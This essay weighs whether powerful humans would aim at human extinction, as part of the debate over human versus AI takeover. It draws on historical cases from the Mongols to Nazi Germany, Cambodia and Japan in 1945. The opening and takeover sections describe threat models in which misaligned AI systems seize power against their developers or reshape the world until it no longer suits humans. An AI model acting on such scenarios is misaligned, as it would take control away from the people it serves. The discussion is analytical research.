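# Whether Powerful Humans Would Aim at Human Extinction

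## What it means to aim at human extinction

Writers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare two ways one power could take over the world. A person or small group might seize control, perhaps with obedient AI systems, or AI systems might seize control for themselves. In January 2025, a contributor to the thread *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place, argued that an AI takeover would be far more likely than a human takeover to kill everyone, partly because "almost no competent humans have human extinction as a goal." Another contributor objected that nobody has ever held enough power to test this.

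The thread was a response to *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), an essay in which the researcher Tom Davidson leaned towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. If the claim about competent humans holds, even a very cruel human ruler would probably leave people alive, so extinction would be a reason to fear an AI takeover more than a human one. How much the claim establishes depends on what "extinction", "goal" and "competent" mean.

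### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Human extinction is the death of every human being. A catastrophe that killed 99 percent of eight billion people would not be extinction, because it would leave eighty million survivors, roughly the population of Germany. Humanity could go extinct through omnicide, the deliberate killing of all human beings, or without any killing, if everyone stopped having children.

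Philosophers who study existential catastrophe tend to group extinction with outcomes that some people would survive. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists several. After a nuclear war or a pandemic, a much smaller population might live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation. An oppressive regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Greaves looks for a definition that covers all these cases because risk analysts regard them as similarly bad. This grouping is less useful for studying motives, because a person can want one of these outcomes without wanting extinction. Someone who hopes to rule the world forever wants living subjects, and someone who hates industrial society may want it to collapse and hope that the survivors live better afterwards.

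Disempowerment means that most or all people lose any real influence over what happens, whether or not they survive. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, divides it into domination (somebody holds illegitimate power over you), incapacitation (you can no longer build a decent life, with food, shelter and social ties) and disenfranchisement (humanity as a species no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation). On that last definition, a single human dictator would not disenfranchise humanity, because a human would still be deciding, even though everyone else would have lost their influence. Bales also links disempowerment to extinction, because many decisions now rest with people who care whether humanity continues, and that safeguard would be lost if AI systems without this concern took over those decisions.

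The word "human" is also ambiguous. *‘Humanity’*, a philosophical paper on the term, argues that whether and how we ought to prevent extinction often depends on what we take humanity to be. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* separates terminal extinction, in which our species disappears for good, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors such as superintelligent AIs or genetically modified descendants. People who favour replacing biological humanity with successors they think more valuable want terminal extinction without final extinction. They may sincerely say that they oppose the end of humanity, because they count the successors as part of it. Greaves allows that such a replacement need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors are intelligent and sentient. Whether or not it would be a catastrophe, a person who wants every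 human being to die and machines to carry on wants human extinction.

### Five relations to extinction

A plan can lead to everyone's death in at least five ways, but the planner wants extinction for its own sake in only one of them.

A final aim is something a person wants for its own sake. It is also called a "terminal goal" in the literature, a term unrelated to "terminal extinction". For example, a man who loathes human beings and wants there to be none would refuse wealth, revenge on his enemies or a restored wilderness in exchange for letting people live, because none of these is his aim.

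An instrumental aim is something a person wants because it serves another aim. Suppose that a small sect wants all suffering to stop, concludes that this requires an empty planet, and starts breeding a lethal virus. The sect intends to kill everyone, but only as a means to end suffering. Truthdig describes similar reasoning among people who want to eliminate suffering entirely, which would require eliminating all present beings and all possible future ones. So if "goal" means "final aim", some people who were trying to kill everyone would not count as having extinction as a goal. The claim that powerful humans would not aim at extinction is therefore reassuring only if it covers instrumental aims too.

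Extinction can also be a side effect, a result that the actor foresees but neither wants nor uses. For example, an ageing ruler might order machines to cover the continents with factories, knowing that the heat will make the planet uninhabitable some decades after his death. He would be just as pleased if people found a way to live among the factories. Bales describes a similar path for AI systems, which might acquire resources and reshape the world until it no longer suits humans. He cites the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that people who change the physical world generally also change the conditions in which others live. This path requires only indifference, and Davidson remarks that some humans may not care about extinction as such.

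In a case of accepted risk, the actor knowingly risks human extinction in pursuit of something else. For example, a team of biologists might believe that its new organism has a one in fifty chance of escaping and killing everyone, but go ahead because a rival laboratory is close behind. The biologists would be horrified if the organism did kill everyone.

A conditional threat is a commitment to cause mass death if others act in a stated way, made to deter them from doing so. For example, a government might build a device that will poison the atmosphere if a foreign army crosses the border, and tell its neighbours about it. The government hopes never to use the device, and nobody dies if the threat works.

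One way to tell these cases apart is to ask how each actor would see humanity's survival. The misanthrope and the sect would see it as a failure, although the sect would accept it if someone found another way to abolish suffering. The ruler would not care, and the biologists would be relieved. The government would see survival as the whole point of its policy.

This is why evidence that rules out extinction as a final aim may leave the other four relations open. Suppose we know from a conqueror's letters that he doted on his grandchildren and planned a dynasty to last a thousand years. He clearly did not want extinction for its own sake. But he could still have risked it, since people take risks with what they love, or threatened it to protect his dynasty. The letters are some evidence that he would not have chosen extinction as a means or tolerated it as a side effect, but they are weaker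 evidence than they seem. He needed soldiers, farmers and taxpayers, so we can't tell from the letters how he would have treated strangers if he had not needed them.

The forum comment applies the narrower test only to people. Its author asks whether humans have extinction as a goal, then adds that many possible goals of an AI would end in human extinction whether or not extinction was among them. This compares human aims with AI outcomes, but a fair comparison has to consider all five relations for both humans and AI.

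### Competent actors and two kinds of takeover

A competent actor is a person or group able to make a long-term plan, hold an organisation together and carry the plan out. The restriction to competent actors is reasonable, because a wish for extinction matters little in someone who cannot organise anything. But the claim becomes empty if we call people incompetent because they want humanity to end, since no competent person could then want it by definition. Competence therefore has to mean skill at achieving goals, whatever those goals are.

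In a human takeover, one person or a small group seizes effectively all power, perhaps with AI systems that obey them. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize effectively all power against their developers' intentions. This literature uses "power" broadly. Bales takes it to be roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, so money, technology and control of an army all count. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* uses "takeover-seeking" for an AI, or a set of AIs, that actively tries to take over the world. The term is useful because it also covers attempts that fail.

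A takeover by humans may also lead to a takeover by AI. A contributor to the forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, an essay on how a small group could use AI to seize power, argues that anyone who tried this would probably also make it easy for misaligned systems (those with goals their makers did not intend) to take power for themselves. The plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. A person with no wish to end humanity could therefore hand that decision to a system with quite different aims.

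Motives matter more when fewer people control the means of causing extinction. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one person in a thousand would go along with a plan to kill everyone. If the plan needs three people who decide independently, the chance that all three agree is one in a billion. If one person can carry it out alone, the chance is one in a thousand, a million times higher. Real organisations are less likely to stop such a plan, because leaders recruit like-minded people, punish refusal and hide the purpose of tasks from those who perform them. Still, some human subordinates might refuse a ruler's orders. If obedient machines replaced them, the safeguard that Bales describes would depend only on the ruler's character.

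The word "almost" also matters. If a thousand people each separately gained the means to cause human extinction, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to use them, the chance that at least one would act is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. A motive rare enough to ignore in a single ruler chosen at random becomes a serious danger when many people have the means. People who seize power are also not a random sample, and Davidson expects them to be unusually self-obsessed.

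### Inferring aims from records

Each kind of evidence about what powerful people want has its own weakness. The history of conquest and mass killing shows what rulers did with great power, but none of them had enough to do without everyone else. The decisions leaders made when they faced defeat or nuclear war are closest to the choice in question, but there are few of them, and the accounts were often written by the people who made them. Some people say outright that they want humanity to go extinct, but many of them have no means to act, and The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back* observes that it can be unclear whether antihumanist writers hope for literal extinction or only for the collapse of present culture. Surveys and personality tests reach large numbers of people, but their answers have no consequences for them, and few have ever seized power. Statements by AI developers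 come from people close to the relevant technology, but those people also have investors and rivals to impress. Arguments about motive can address absolute power directly, but they rest on assumptions about how people would behave in a position that nobody has held.

Interpreting the historical evidence depends heavily on how historians work out what somebody wanted. They look first for orders, because an order commits men, money and transport, and a ruler who gives one expects obedience. The exceptions in an order are often the most informative part. A command to kill a city's inhabitants but spare its craftsmen shows that the ruler had a use for craftsmen. Plans show what was supposed to happen afterward. A ruler who assigns conquered land to settlers, or sets the following year's taxes, expects there to be people who will farm the land and pay.

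Private remarks to trusted associates, recorded in diaries, letters or minutes, are useful evidence of a person's aims because the speaker has less reason to perform. They can still mislead, since courtiers flatter, people say things in anger that they don't mean for long, and witnesses write memoirs to excuse themselves. Historians therefore compare what people said with what they did, especially when two possible aims would have led to different actions. If a general says he wants only the enemy's surrender but keeps killing after they have surrendered, with nothing to gain from it, his conduct is better evidence of his aim than his words.

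Boasts and propaganda are weak evidence that an actor aims at human extinction, because he may have good reason to produce them whether or not he has that aim. Evidence multiplies the odds that he has the aim by the probability of seeing that evidence if he has it, divided by the probability if he doesn't. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1,000, and that a ruler who meant to kill everyone would boast of it four times in five, while a ruler who only wanted to frighten his enemies would make the same boast two times in five. The boast doubles the odds to 2 to 1,000. Now suppose that a historian instead finds a secret order to burn the grain stores on which the ruler's own people depend, and that a ruler with the aim would give such an order one time in ten, while a ruler without it would do so one time in ten thousand. The order multiplies the starting odds by a thousand, which makes them even.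 Historians seldom put numbers on such judgements, but the same reasoning applies.

Conditional threats are the hardest case for this method. A government that wants others to believe its threat has to actually build the weapons, train the crews and write the orders, so its archive may look much the same whether it hopes never to fire or intends to. Historians then have to examine the conditions in the orders: who may launch, on what warning, and whether anyone may still call off the attack.

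## What conquerors and exterminating regimes wanted

Conquest and mass killing are the closest historical test of how people treat strangers once they can do almost anything to them. For each case, it helps to ask who was meant to die, who was meant to live, what the killing was for, and which sources show this. Histories of atrocity naturally focus on the first question, but the second matters more here because anyone aiming at human extinction would intend nobody to live.

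### The Mongols and the value of taxpayers

The Mongol armies that invaded north China in 1211 served rulers who meant to bring the whole world under one khan. Peoples that submitted had to put their resources at the khan's disposal, and Mongol officials took censuses from China to the principalities of Rus' to find out what those resources were. Cities that fought back risked massacre. According to Song Zizhen, a Chinese official of the period, Mongol law required death for any enemy who resisted with even one arrow or stone.

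Song also left the best-known account of a proposal to empty a conquered country of its people. In 1267 he wrote a long funerary inscription for Yelü Chucai, a scholar who had served Genghis Khan as secretary and astrologer and then ran the civil administration for Genghis's son Ögedei. The historian de Rachewiltz translated and annotated the text in *Sino-Mongol culture contacts in the XIII century* (1960).

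According to Song, the granaries and treasuries were empty when Ögedei took the throne in 1229. A courtier, probably named Begder, and several others told him that the northern Chinese were of no use to him and that it would be better to wipe them out and let their farmland turn into pasture. Yelü Chucai replied that the court got nothing from the country only because it had never tried to raise revenue there. He listed what the khan could tax (land, trade, liquor, vinegar, salt, iron, and the produce of mountains and marshes) and estimated the yearly yield at 500,000 ounces of silver, 80,000 bolts of silk and 400,000 bushels of grain. The silver would weigh nearly 19 tonnes and the grain almost 29,000 tonnes, using the modern unit equivalents in *Yelü Chucai's Movement in the Mongolian Court Described in Yuanshi* (Sletneva, 2022). Ögedei answered that this would be more than the state needed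 and told Yelü Chucai to try.

Yelü Chucai set up tax offices in ten districts and staffed them with scholars, many of whom had worked for the Jin dynasty, which the Mongols were then destroying. In the autumn of 1231 officials brought Ögedei the silver, the silk and the granary inventories, and the totals matched Yelü Chucai's forecast. Ögedei put him in charge of the Secretariat that same day. Sletneva reports that by 1243 salt from a single region brought in 900,000 ounces of silver a year, more than the 500,000 Yelü Chucai had originally expected from all the state monopolies of north China.

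If Song's account is accurate, millions of people survived because somebody worked out what they were worth alive. There are good reasons to doubt parts of it. Song knew Yelü Chucai personally and could draw on an obituary and a tomb inscription that have since disappeared, but he was writing a eulogy. His eulogy also says that a green animal with one horn spoke to Genghis Khan's bodyguards and advised their master to go home. Song also claimed that Yelü Chucai made the Mongols and Central Asians living in north China pay the same taxes as the Chinese, and de Rachewiltz concludes that this never happened. Neither the Persian historians nor the *Secret History of the Mongols*, a Mongol chronicle, mentions Yelü Chucai, which led the Turkologist W. Barthold to suspect that Chinese writers had inflated his role. De Rachewiltz could find no other reference to Begder.

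The dynasty's official history, the *Yuanshi*, has a slightly different version. In it, the courtiers want to clear the country of Chinese, which could mean expelling them rather than killing them, and Yelü Chucai argues that Ögedei will need supplies for his coming war in the south. Scholars compiled the *Yuanshi* in haste between 1368 and 1370, after the dynasty had fallen. Humble (2018), in *Biographical rhetorics*, uses the biographies of Yelü Chucai as a case study and finds that the compilers reworked such lives to present bureaucratic government as a moral good and the common people as deserving its benefits. The story of a learned minister using a tax estimate to defeat a barbarous proposal suits that purpose well.

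In the most recent assessment, *Organization of the Mongol Taxation Policy in the Conquered Lands*, Gatin, Abzalov and colleagues (2026) call the supposed intention to exterminate the settled population clearly an exaggeration. They think the plunder was real and explains how talk of useless subjects could have arisen. Mongol commanders kept what they took from the districts they controlled, so nothing reached the khan's treasury, and the court could easily conclude that the Chinese had nothing to give. Sletneva warns that Chinese accounts of Genghis Khan's associates contain embellishments, but accepts that the court was divided. Some generals and courtiers feared that mixing with a settled people would destroy the traits that had brought the Mongols to power. They also stood to lose their plunder to the new tax offices, and some of them later tried to have Yelü Chucai put to death.

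The story is therefore weak evidence that the Mongol elite ever planned a massacre on this scale. It is somewhat better evidence of the kind of argument that an experienced official thought would persuade a khan. Song used this kind of argument again in describing the fall of Kaifeng, the Jin capital, in 1233. The general Subutai wanted to kill everyone inside because the city had held out for so long and he had lost so many men. Yelü Chucai asked what use the land would be without its people, and Ögedei hesitated. He agreed only after hearing that armourers, goldsmiths, officials and rich families had all gathered in the city, and that the Mongols would gain nothing from the siege if they killed them. He then spared everyone except the Wanyan, the Jin ruling clan, who might have claimed the throne.

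Sources besides Song document Mongol conduct over the following decades, which is consistent with his account. Ögedei ordered a census of north China in 1234, and later rulers remitted taxes and stored grain for farmers in districts that the war had ruined. In 1262, the government adopted roughly the reverse of Begder's proposal. It forbade nomads to let their animals roam over farmland because it expected successful peasants to pay more tax, as Asia for Educators' *The Mongols in China* recounts.

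Conquered people were worth something to the Mongols alive, but that did not make their lives good. Song wrote that Mongol princes and generals held almost half the population of north China as slaves by 1234, and that Ögedei for a time threatened death to anyone who gave food or shelter to an escaped captive. Ögedei also eventually let merchants and officials collect taxes in return for a fixed payment, and Gatin and colleagues note that these collectors could take twice the legal rate or more. But even if Begder said everything that Song attributed to him, he wanted grass for Mongol herds, so he meant the Mongols to survive.

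### Land and labour in settler colonies

Being able to pay taxes gave people little protection from conquerors who intended to farm the land themselves. Wolfe (2006), in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, argues that settler colonies always tend towards eliminating the people who already live there, because settlers want territory, whatever they say about race, religion or civilisation, and native people are in the way simply by living on it. Elimination includes killing, expulsion, confinement, intermarriage and assimilation, all of which can end a people's existence as the prior owners of the land. Wolfe therefore holds that settler colonialism is always eliminatory but only sometimes genocidal.

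His comparison of two groups in the United States shows the role of self-interest. Slaveholders owned the children of enslaved women, so a growing Black population made them richer, and American law and custom came to count people with any known African ancestry as Black. A growing Indian population meant more people with a claim to the land, and officials tended to regard people of mixed descent as less Indian with each generation. White Americans widely held both groups in contempt, but they wanted the Black population to grow and the Indian population to shrink.

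Both motives were present in California. About 150,000 Native people lived there in 1846, when the United States began to take the territory from Mexico, and by 1870 only about 30,000 remained. Disease and hunger caused many of the deaths. In *An American Genocide* (2016), the historian Benjamin Madley also documents more than 9,000 killings by settlers, militias and soldiers. The state government paid for militia expeditions, and in 1851 its first governor, Peter Burnett, told the legislature to expect a war of extermination that would last until the Indian race was extinct. Yet a state law of 1850 allowed settlers to force Native people to work, and many ranchers and farmers relied on their labor. Miners and stockmen who wanted the land to themselves had no such reason to keep Native people alive.

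Burnett's remark is about as close as an elected official in a settler colony came to announcing extinction as an outcome. But he was speaking of one people, and he assumed another would live on their land. Opinion differs on whether he was recommending the war or only predicting it, but the state's spending on the militias matters more than his wording.

A conquered people can be nearly wiped out even when their conquerors want their labour. Spanish colonists on Hispaniola wanted the Taíno alive to mine gold and grow food, and the Spanish crown wanted them as subjects and converts. Forced labour, hunger, violence and eventually epidemics still destroyed nearly the whole population within about two generations. Estimates of the population in 1492 range from around a hundred thousand to more than a million, and a count in 1514 recorded roughly 26,000. The colonists replaced the lost workers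 with captives from other islands and then from Africa.

This could happen without anyone wanting the Taíno dead. Their deaths were a side effect that the colonists could tolerate as long as ships kept bringing replacement workers. A ruler's need for workers therefore protects workers in general much better than it protects any one people, and it may protect nobody once the ruler has machines to do the work.

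### Nazi plans for eastern Europe

Nazi Germany wanted land and food from eastern Europe, and its officials estimated how many people would have to die or leave for Germany to get them. On 2 May 1941, seven weeks before Germany invaded the Soviet Union, senior civil servants met to plan the economy of the territory it would conquer. They agreed that the German army would live off Soviet food and that millions of people would starve as a result. In guidelines written that month, economic planners said that tens of millions would become superfluous and would have to die or move to Siberia. Historians call this policy the Hunger Plan.

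In the interview *The Nazi killing mentality*, the economic historian Adam Tooze says the planners expected 30 to 40 million people to starve, and argues that the plan never became fully operational. Germany had too few troops behind the front to keep that many people from finding food. But the army could starve its captives, and millions of Soviet prisoners of war died.

These deaths fall somewhere between a means and a side effect. The planners wanted grain for German soldiers and civilians, and they could have it only if the people who normally ate it went without. They did not want an empty country. The famine zones were mainly the industrial cities and the forest regions of the north, which consumed more food than they produced, while farmers in the fertile south were to keep growing grain. The minutes and guidelines are strong evidence of these aims because officials wrote them to instruct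 one another.

The Generalplan Ost, or Master Plan for the East, covered the decades after the expected German victory. SS planners produced several versions, and one of the most important has not survived. Historians know it chiefly through comments written in April 1942 by Erhard Wetzel, an official in the Ministry for the Occupied Eastern Territories. By his account, the planners estimated that the region had about 45 million inhabitants and intended to remove about 31 million of them, including more than 80 percent of the Poles, and let the rest stay. German settlers would take over the land over about thirty years. Wetzel thought the planners had undercounted and that the number to be removed was much higher.

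Expulsion on that scale would have killed enormous numbers of people, and the planners must have seen this. Germany had already driven out large numbers of Poles under earlier schemes, and by the end of the war it had forcibly moved more than 1.7 million of them. Wetzel nevertheless rejected killing the Poles outright, the way the regime was by then killing the Jews, and suggested sending some to Siberia and others to South America. He argued that killing them would burden the German people with guilt and make neighbouring nations fear they would be next. The second reason is strategic, and it would no longer apply if Germany had no neighbours left to worry about.

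The same regime was trying hard to produce more Germans. From 1933 it lent money to newly married couples and cancelled a quarter of the debt for each child they had. It awarded medals to mothers of four or more children and prosecuted abortion more severely. The SS ran maternity homes, called Lebensborn, for women who met its racial criteria. Wetzel recommended the opposite for the peoples of the east, including contraception, easier abortion and propaganda against large families. Within Germany, doctors and courts forced sterilisation on roughly 400,000 people they judged hereditarily unfit, and the regime murdered tens of thousands of disabled patients. Its leaders were planning a future population and were willing to murder people they thought did not belong in it.

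Historians disagree about how much Hitler wanted to conquer. Eberhard Jäckel and Hugh Trevor-Roper thought his central aim was a land empire in eastern Europe that would make Germany master of the continent. Andreas Hillgruber and Klaus Hildebrand argued that he wanted to dominate the world and meant to do it in stages. Germany would first take Europe and European Russia, then acquire colonies in Africa and an ocean-going fleet, and finally struggle with the United States, though he might leave that last stage to a later generation.

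Those who believe in the wider aim point to the book Hitler dictated in 1928 but never published, which discussed a future contest with America, and to the huge naval programme he approved in January 1939. Sceptics reply that he spoke of world power in vague and changing terms, often to impress his listeners, and that he never had a workable plan for defeating the United States. The naval programme seems the better evidence, since battleships used steel that the army badly wanted, but he suspended most of it when war broke out that September. The dispute is still partly about how much weight to give to statements he did not live to act on.

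On the widest reading of his aims, Hitler wanted Germans to dominate a world in which other peoples served them, dwindled or disappeared. Neither group of historians claims he wanted a world without people. In March 1945, when he had already lost the war, he ordered the demolition of Germany's own infrastructure, which raises the separate question of what leaders want in defeat.

### Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge

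The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from April 1975 to January 1979, are a useful test because most of their victims belonged to the nation they claimed to be saving. Most estimates put the deaths from execution, starvation, overwork and disease at 1.5 to 2 million, about a fifth to a quarter of a population of nearly 8 million.

The leadership emptied the cities and put almost everyone to work in the countryside. It singled out officials and soldiers of the old government, many educated people, the Vietnamese minority and the Muslim Cham, and later repeatedly purged its own party. The killing was supposed to secure the revolution and rid the country of enemies. The leaders counted more and more people as enemies as harvests fell short of their targets and they looked for saboteurs.

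Pol Pot, the party's leader, wanted many more Cambodians. In 1976 and 1977 he spoke of raising the population to 15 or 20 million within about ten years, roughly double what it had been. Local officials married couples in groups, often to partners they hardly knew, and pressed them to have children. But the leaders' other policies caused hunger and exhaustion that left many women unable to conceive. The marriages are better evidence of what the leaders wanted than the speeches, which could have been propaganda. Arranging marriages took effort, and it is hard to see why a leadership that wanted the country empty would have bothered.

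Some evidence points the other way. François Ponchaud, a French priest who collected refugees' testimony, reported a saying among Khmer Rouge cadres that one or two million young people would be enough to build the new Cambodia. Critics questioned his source. A second-hand slogan is weaker evidence than the leader's stated policy, though it may well reflect how local commanders felt about the people under them. In May 1978 state radio made a similar calculation about the war with Vietnam, saying that if each Cambodian killed thirty Vietnamese, two million Cambodians could destroy a nation of fifty million, and six million Cambodians would remain. Whoever wrote this was prepared to lose a quarter of the country's people, but still counted how many would survive.

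### When extinction became thinkable

Genghis Khan and the colonists of Hispaniola could hardly have aimed at human extinction in the modern sense, because they did not have the idea. Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, traces its development in *X-Risk* (2020). In most of the stories people have told over thousands of years about the end of the world, a god ends it for a purpose, and souls or a chosen few survive. The modern idea is that a species can disappear for good, through natural causes or its own mistakes, and that the loss serves no purpose.

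Moynihan argues that a widespread philosophical assumption long made human extinction hard to imagine. Many thinkers believed that nature contains every kind of being that could exist, so a species that vanished from one place must survive in another or return in time, and other planets probably had people of their own. Even Denis Diderot, who supposed in the eighteenth century that humanity might die out, expected it to reappear after a very long interval. In 1796 the anatomist Georges Cuvier compared the bones of living and fossil elephants and made a persuasive case that whole species had disappeared permanently. Thirty years later Mary Shelley published *The Last Man*, a novel in which a plague leaves a single survivor.

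Some earlier ruler may have wished everybody dead, since that wish requires no knowledge of biology. The Roman historian Suetonius wrote that the emperor Caligula wished the Roman people had a single neck, but this was a wish about Rome, and Suetonius was a hostile source writing decades later. A plan to kill everybody requires more than a wish, and a thirteenth-century khan did not know that the Americas existed, had no means of killing the people there, and is unlikely to have thought of humanity as one species among many that could come to an end.

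This limits what we can learn from the older cases. If a ruler would almost certainly have lacked the aim whatever his character, then the fact that he lacked it is almost no evidence of what a similar man would do if he understood that human extinction was possible and had the means to cause it. Counting every conqueror since antiquity as a separate person who declined to end humanity would make the evidence look far stronger than it is. The Mongols are still useful evidence on a narrower question, which is how conquerors weigh the lives of people they don't care about against the uses of their land.

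The twentieth-century regimes deserve more weight, because their leaders lived when the idea of human extinction was familiar. In *Mein Kampf*, Hitler warned that if the Jews triumphed, the planet would once more travel through space without any human beings on it. The passage is propaganda, but it shows that he expected his readers to see an empty Earth as a disaster, which he claimed his politics would prevent.

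### Killing for a population that would remain

In each case, the people who planned or carried out the killing wanted room, food, wealth or safety for a group of their own, which they usually expected to grow. The settlement, the loans to young couples and the forced marriages were all meant to produce or support people who would be alive decades later. Someone whose final aim was extinction would have had no reason to do any of this, except as a disguise.

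Most of the killers also made exceptions for people they could use. Ögedei spared Kaifeng's craftsmen. The Nazi leadership had let about two million Soviet prisoners die by early 1942, but then began keeping more of them alive because German industry was short of workers.

The murder of about six million Jews is the strongest counterexample to the idea that usefulness holds killers back. In late 1941 German officials in the Baltic region asked whether they should spare Jewish workers whom the army needed. In December the ministry in Berlin told them to disregard economic considerations. In January 1942 Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the Reich Security Main Office, chaired a meeting of senior officials at Wannsee to secure their cooperation in what the regime called the Final Solution. Under the plan recorded in the minutes, the regime would only temporarily spare Jews who could work. They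 would build roads in the east, where most would die, and the regime would have to deal with any survivors, who might otherwise found a new Jewish community.

Heydrich's figures covered some eleven million Jews, including those in Britain, Ireland, Sweden and Switzerland, which Germany did not control. The killing went on even when it hurt the war effort. In November 1943, when German industry was desperately short of labour, SS and police units shot about 42,000 Jewish prisoners in the Lublin district in two days. Most of them were forced labourers.

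If the Nazi regime had judged Jews by their usefulness, it would have kept those prisoners alive. Its leaders believed that Jews as such endangered Germany's existence, so they probably saw the killing as a means to German survival. Whether it was a means or an end made little difference to the victims, because no economic argument, such as an estimate of lost taxes, would have changed that belief.

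Nazi leaders expected German families to inherit the continent, so they were still far from wanting humanity to end. But they were competent. They ran a modern state and used it to try to kill every member of a human group, including infants, wherever they could reach them, even though this hurt their own war effort. Their beliefs about which people deserved to live limited whom they killed. If those beliefs had condemned everyone, it is not obvious that the usefulness of the victims or the difficulty of finding people to do the killing would have stopped them from starting.

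## What leaders did when facing defeat or nuclear war

If powerful people ever come to want everyone dead, defeat is a likely time for it, because someone about to lose everything may have no more use for people. Rulers who expect to win do have a use for them, as the Mongol court and the planners of German settlement did. In 1945 the leaders of Germany and Japan had to decide what would happen to their own populations after a lost war. In the decades that followed, a few leaders acquired or sought weapons that could kill a large share of humanity.

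### Hitler's demolition order

By mid-March 1945, American troops had crossed the Rhine and Germany's last offensive had failed. On 18 March Albert Speer, the armaments minister, sent Hitler a memorandum predicting that the economy would collapse within four to eight weeks. He urged the leadership to preserve whatever the population would need to survive. The next day Hitler issued an order, later known as the Nero Decree, to destroy all transport, communications, industrial and supply installations in Germany that the enemy might use.

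Hitler gave a military reason in the decree, which appears in translation in German History in Documents and Images' *Hitler's "Scorched Earth" Decree (Nero Decree)*. He wrote that Germany had to use every means to weaken the enemy, and that sparing installations in the hope of using them again was a mistake because the enemy would leave only scorched earth when it retreated.

Speer recorded a very different reason in a letter to Hitler dated 29 March, which repeated what Hitler had told him on the evening of the 18th. According to Speer, Hitler said that if Germany lost the war, the nation would perish too, and there was no need to consider what people would require for even a primitive existence. He said it was better to destroy these things, because the nation had proved the weaker one and the future belonged to the stronger people of the east. He added that the Germans who survived would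 be the less valuable ones anyway, since the good ones had fallen.

Speer's letter is better evidence than a memoir because he wrote it to Hitler only eleven days after the conversation it describes. But Hitler never confirmed the account, and Speer qualified it with the words "unless I have misunderstood you". When Speer read the letter aloud at his Nuremberg trial in June 1946, he was defending himself against charges that could have led to his execution. He testified that Hitler had refused to accept the letter, according to Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for IMT*. Speer also testified that in the summer of 1944 Hitler had told a meeting of Gauleiters, the Nazi Party's regional leaders, that a defeated German people would have shown itself too weak and would deserve to go under.

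The orders that followed are consistent with Speer's account, though the court's summary of them also came from him. They required regional leaders to destroy waterworks, gasworks and stores of food and clothing. Martin Bormann, who ran the party's central office, ordered the leaders to march civilians, foreign workers and prisoners of war to the centre of the country, where nobody had arranged to feed them. These orders show that Hitler was willing to let Germans starve, but they do not prove that he wanted them to die, because an army might also burn food stores to deny them to an invader.

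Much of the destruction never happened. Speer testified that he had explosives dropped down mine shafts in the Ruhr, armed workers to defend their plants, and persuaded local commanders and officials to ignore their instructions. Hitler summoned him on 29 March and gave him twenty-four hours to say that Germany could still win. Speer promised his loyalty instead, and Hitler put him back in charge of the demolitions. Speer then used that authority to prevent them. The army kept blowing up bridges, and Hitler had recently had officers shot for failing to destroy one.

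Historians accept that officials obstructed the order but distrust Speer's account of why. Roy (2016), in *The Making of a Gentleman Nazi*, uses Speer's confidential speeches, a colleague's chronicle of his office and his secret letters from prison to argue that he wanted to save industry so it could keep making weapons, not out of concern for his countrymen. Ian Kershaw, quoted in the National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall*, sees the failure to carry out the order as the first obvious sign that Hitler's authority was fading. On either reading, subordinates disobeyed partly because they could see that Hitler would soon be unable to punish them. A ruler in full control, or one whose forces were obedient machines, might not meet the same resistance.

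Even if Speer reported the conversation exactly, Hitler was talking about the end of one nation and had already named its successors, so none of the five relations to human extinction applies. His conduct is better evidence of how far a ruler's attachment to his own people can be trusted. He had justified two decades of politics and the murder of millions by the needs of the German people, but he seems to have stopped caring whether Germans lived once they could no longer win for him.

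Hitler did not consistently want the Germans dead either. Before killing himself he appointed a new government and left a testament calling on Germans to uphold the racial laws, which would be pointless if he expected no Germans to survive. Speer unintentionally supported this reading in a 1977 affidavit, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *The Nuremberg Trials*. He swore that the German people had ultimately meant nothing to Hitler, but his evidence was the testament's last sentence, which he read as an attempt to bind Germans to the hatred of Jews even after the collapse. That implies some Germans would still be alive. Speer's verdict on Hitler's feelings carries little weight, because he had by then spent more than thirty years explaining himself.

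### Japan and the death of the nation

Japan's leaders talked much more openly about national death and planned for a battle that might cause it. Their strategy for 1945, Ketsu Go, was to inflict such heavy losses on an American invasion force that the United States would offer better terms. Propaganda called on the "hundred million", a figure that included Japan's colonies, to die together rather than surrender. When the war ended, the government had about 2.5 million combat-equipped troops and 9,000 kamikaze aircraft in the home islands, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey in *Japan's Struggle to End the War*.

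Japan's leaders were fighting for the *kokutai*, usually translated as "national polity", which at a minimum meant that the emperor would keep his throne. Hasegawa (2007) argues in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* that the whole ruling group, including civilians, was ready to sacrifice millions more Japanese to preserve it. On this account, the death toll in the bombed cities was not among their main concerns, and the bombing worried them chiefly because it might provoke a revolt against the monarchy.

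Some officials saw that this aim could be self-defeating. In July 1945 Japan's ambassador in Moscow, Sato Naotake, cabled the foreign minister, Togo Shigenori, that wrecking the state was a meaningless way to prove one's devotion to the emperor. Togo replied that the whole country would fight on for as long as the enemy demanded unconditional surrender. Neither man knew that American codebreakers were reading the cables, which the National Security Archive summarises, so they had no reason to tailor their messages to the Americans. Togo may still have felt unable to sound conciliatory in an official message.

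The Supreme War Council, six men who could act only if they all agreed, met on 9 August. The United States had bombed Hiroshima three days earlier, Soviet troops had just invaded Manchuria, and news of the bombing of Nagasaki arrived during the meeting. The council split evenly, according to the historian Richard Frank's account for the National WWII Museum. Togo, the prime minister and the navy minister would accept the Allied terms if Japan could keep the imperial institution. The army minister and the two chiefs of staff also insisted that Japan disarm its own forces, try its own war criminals and not be occupied.

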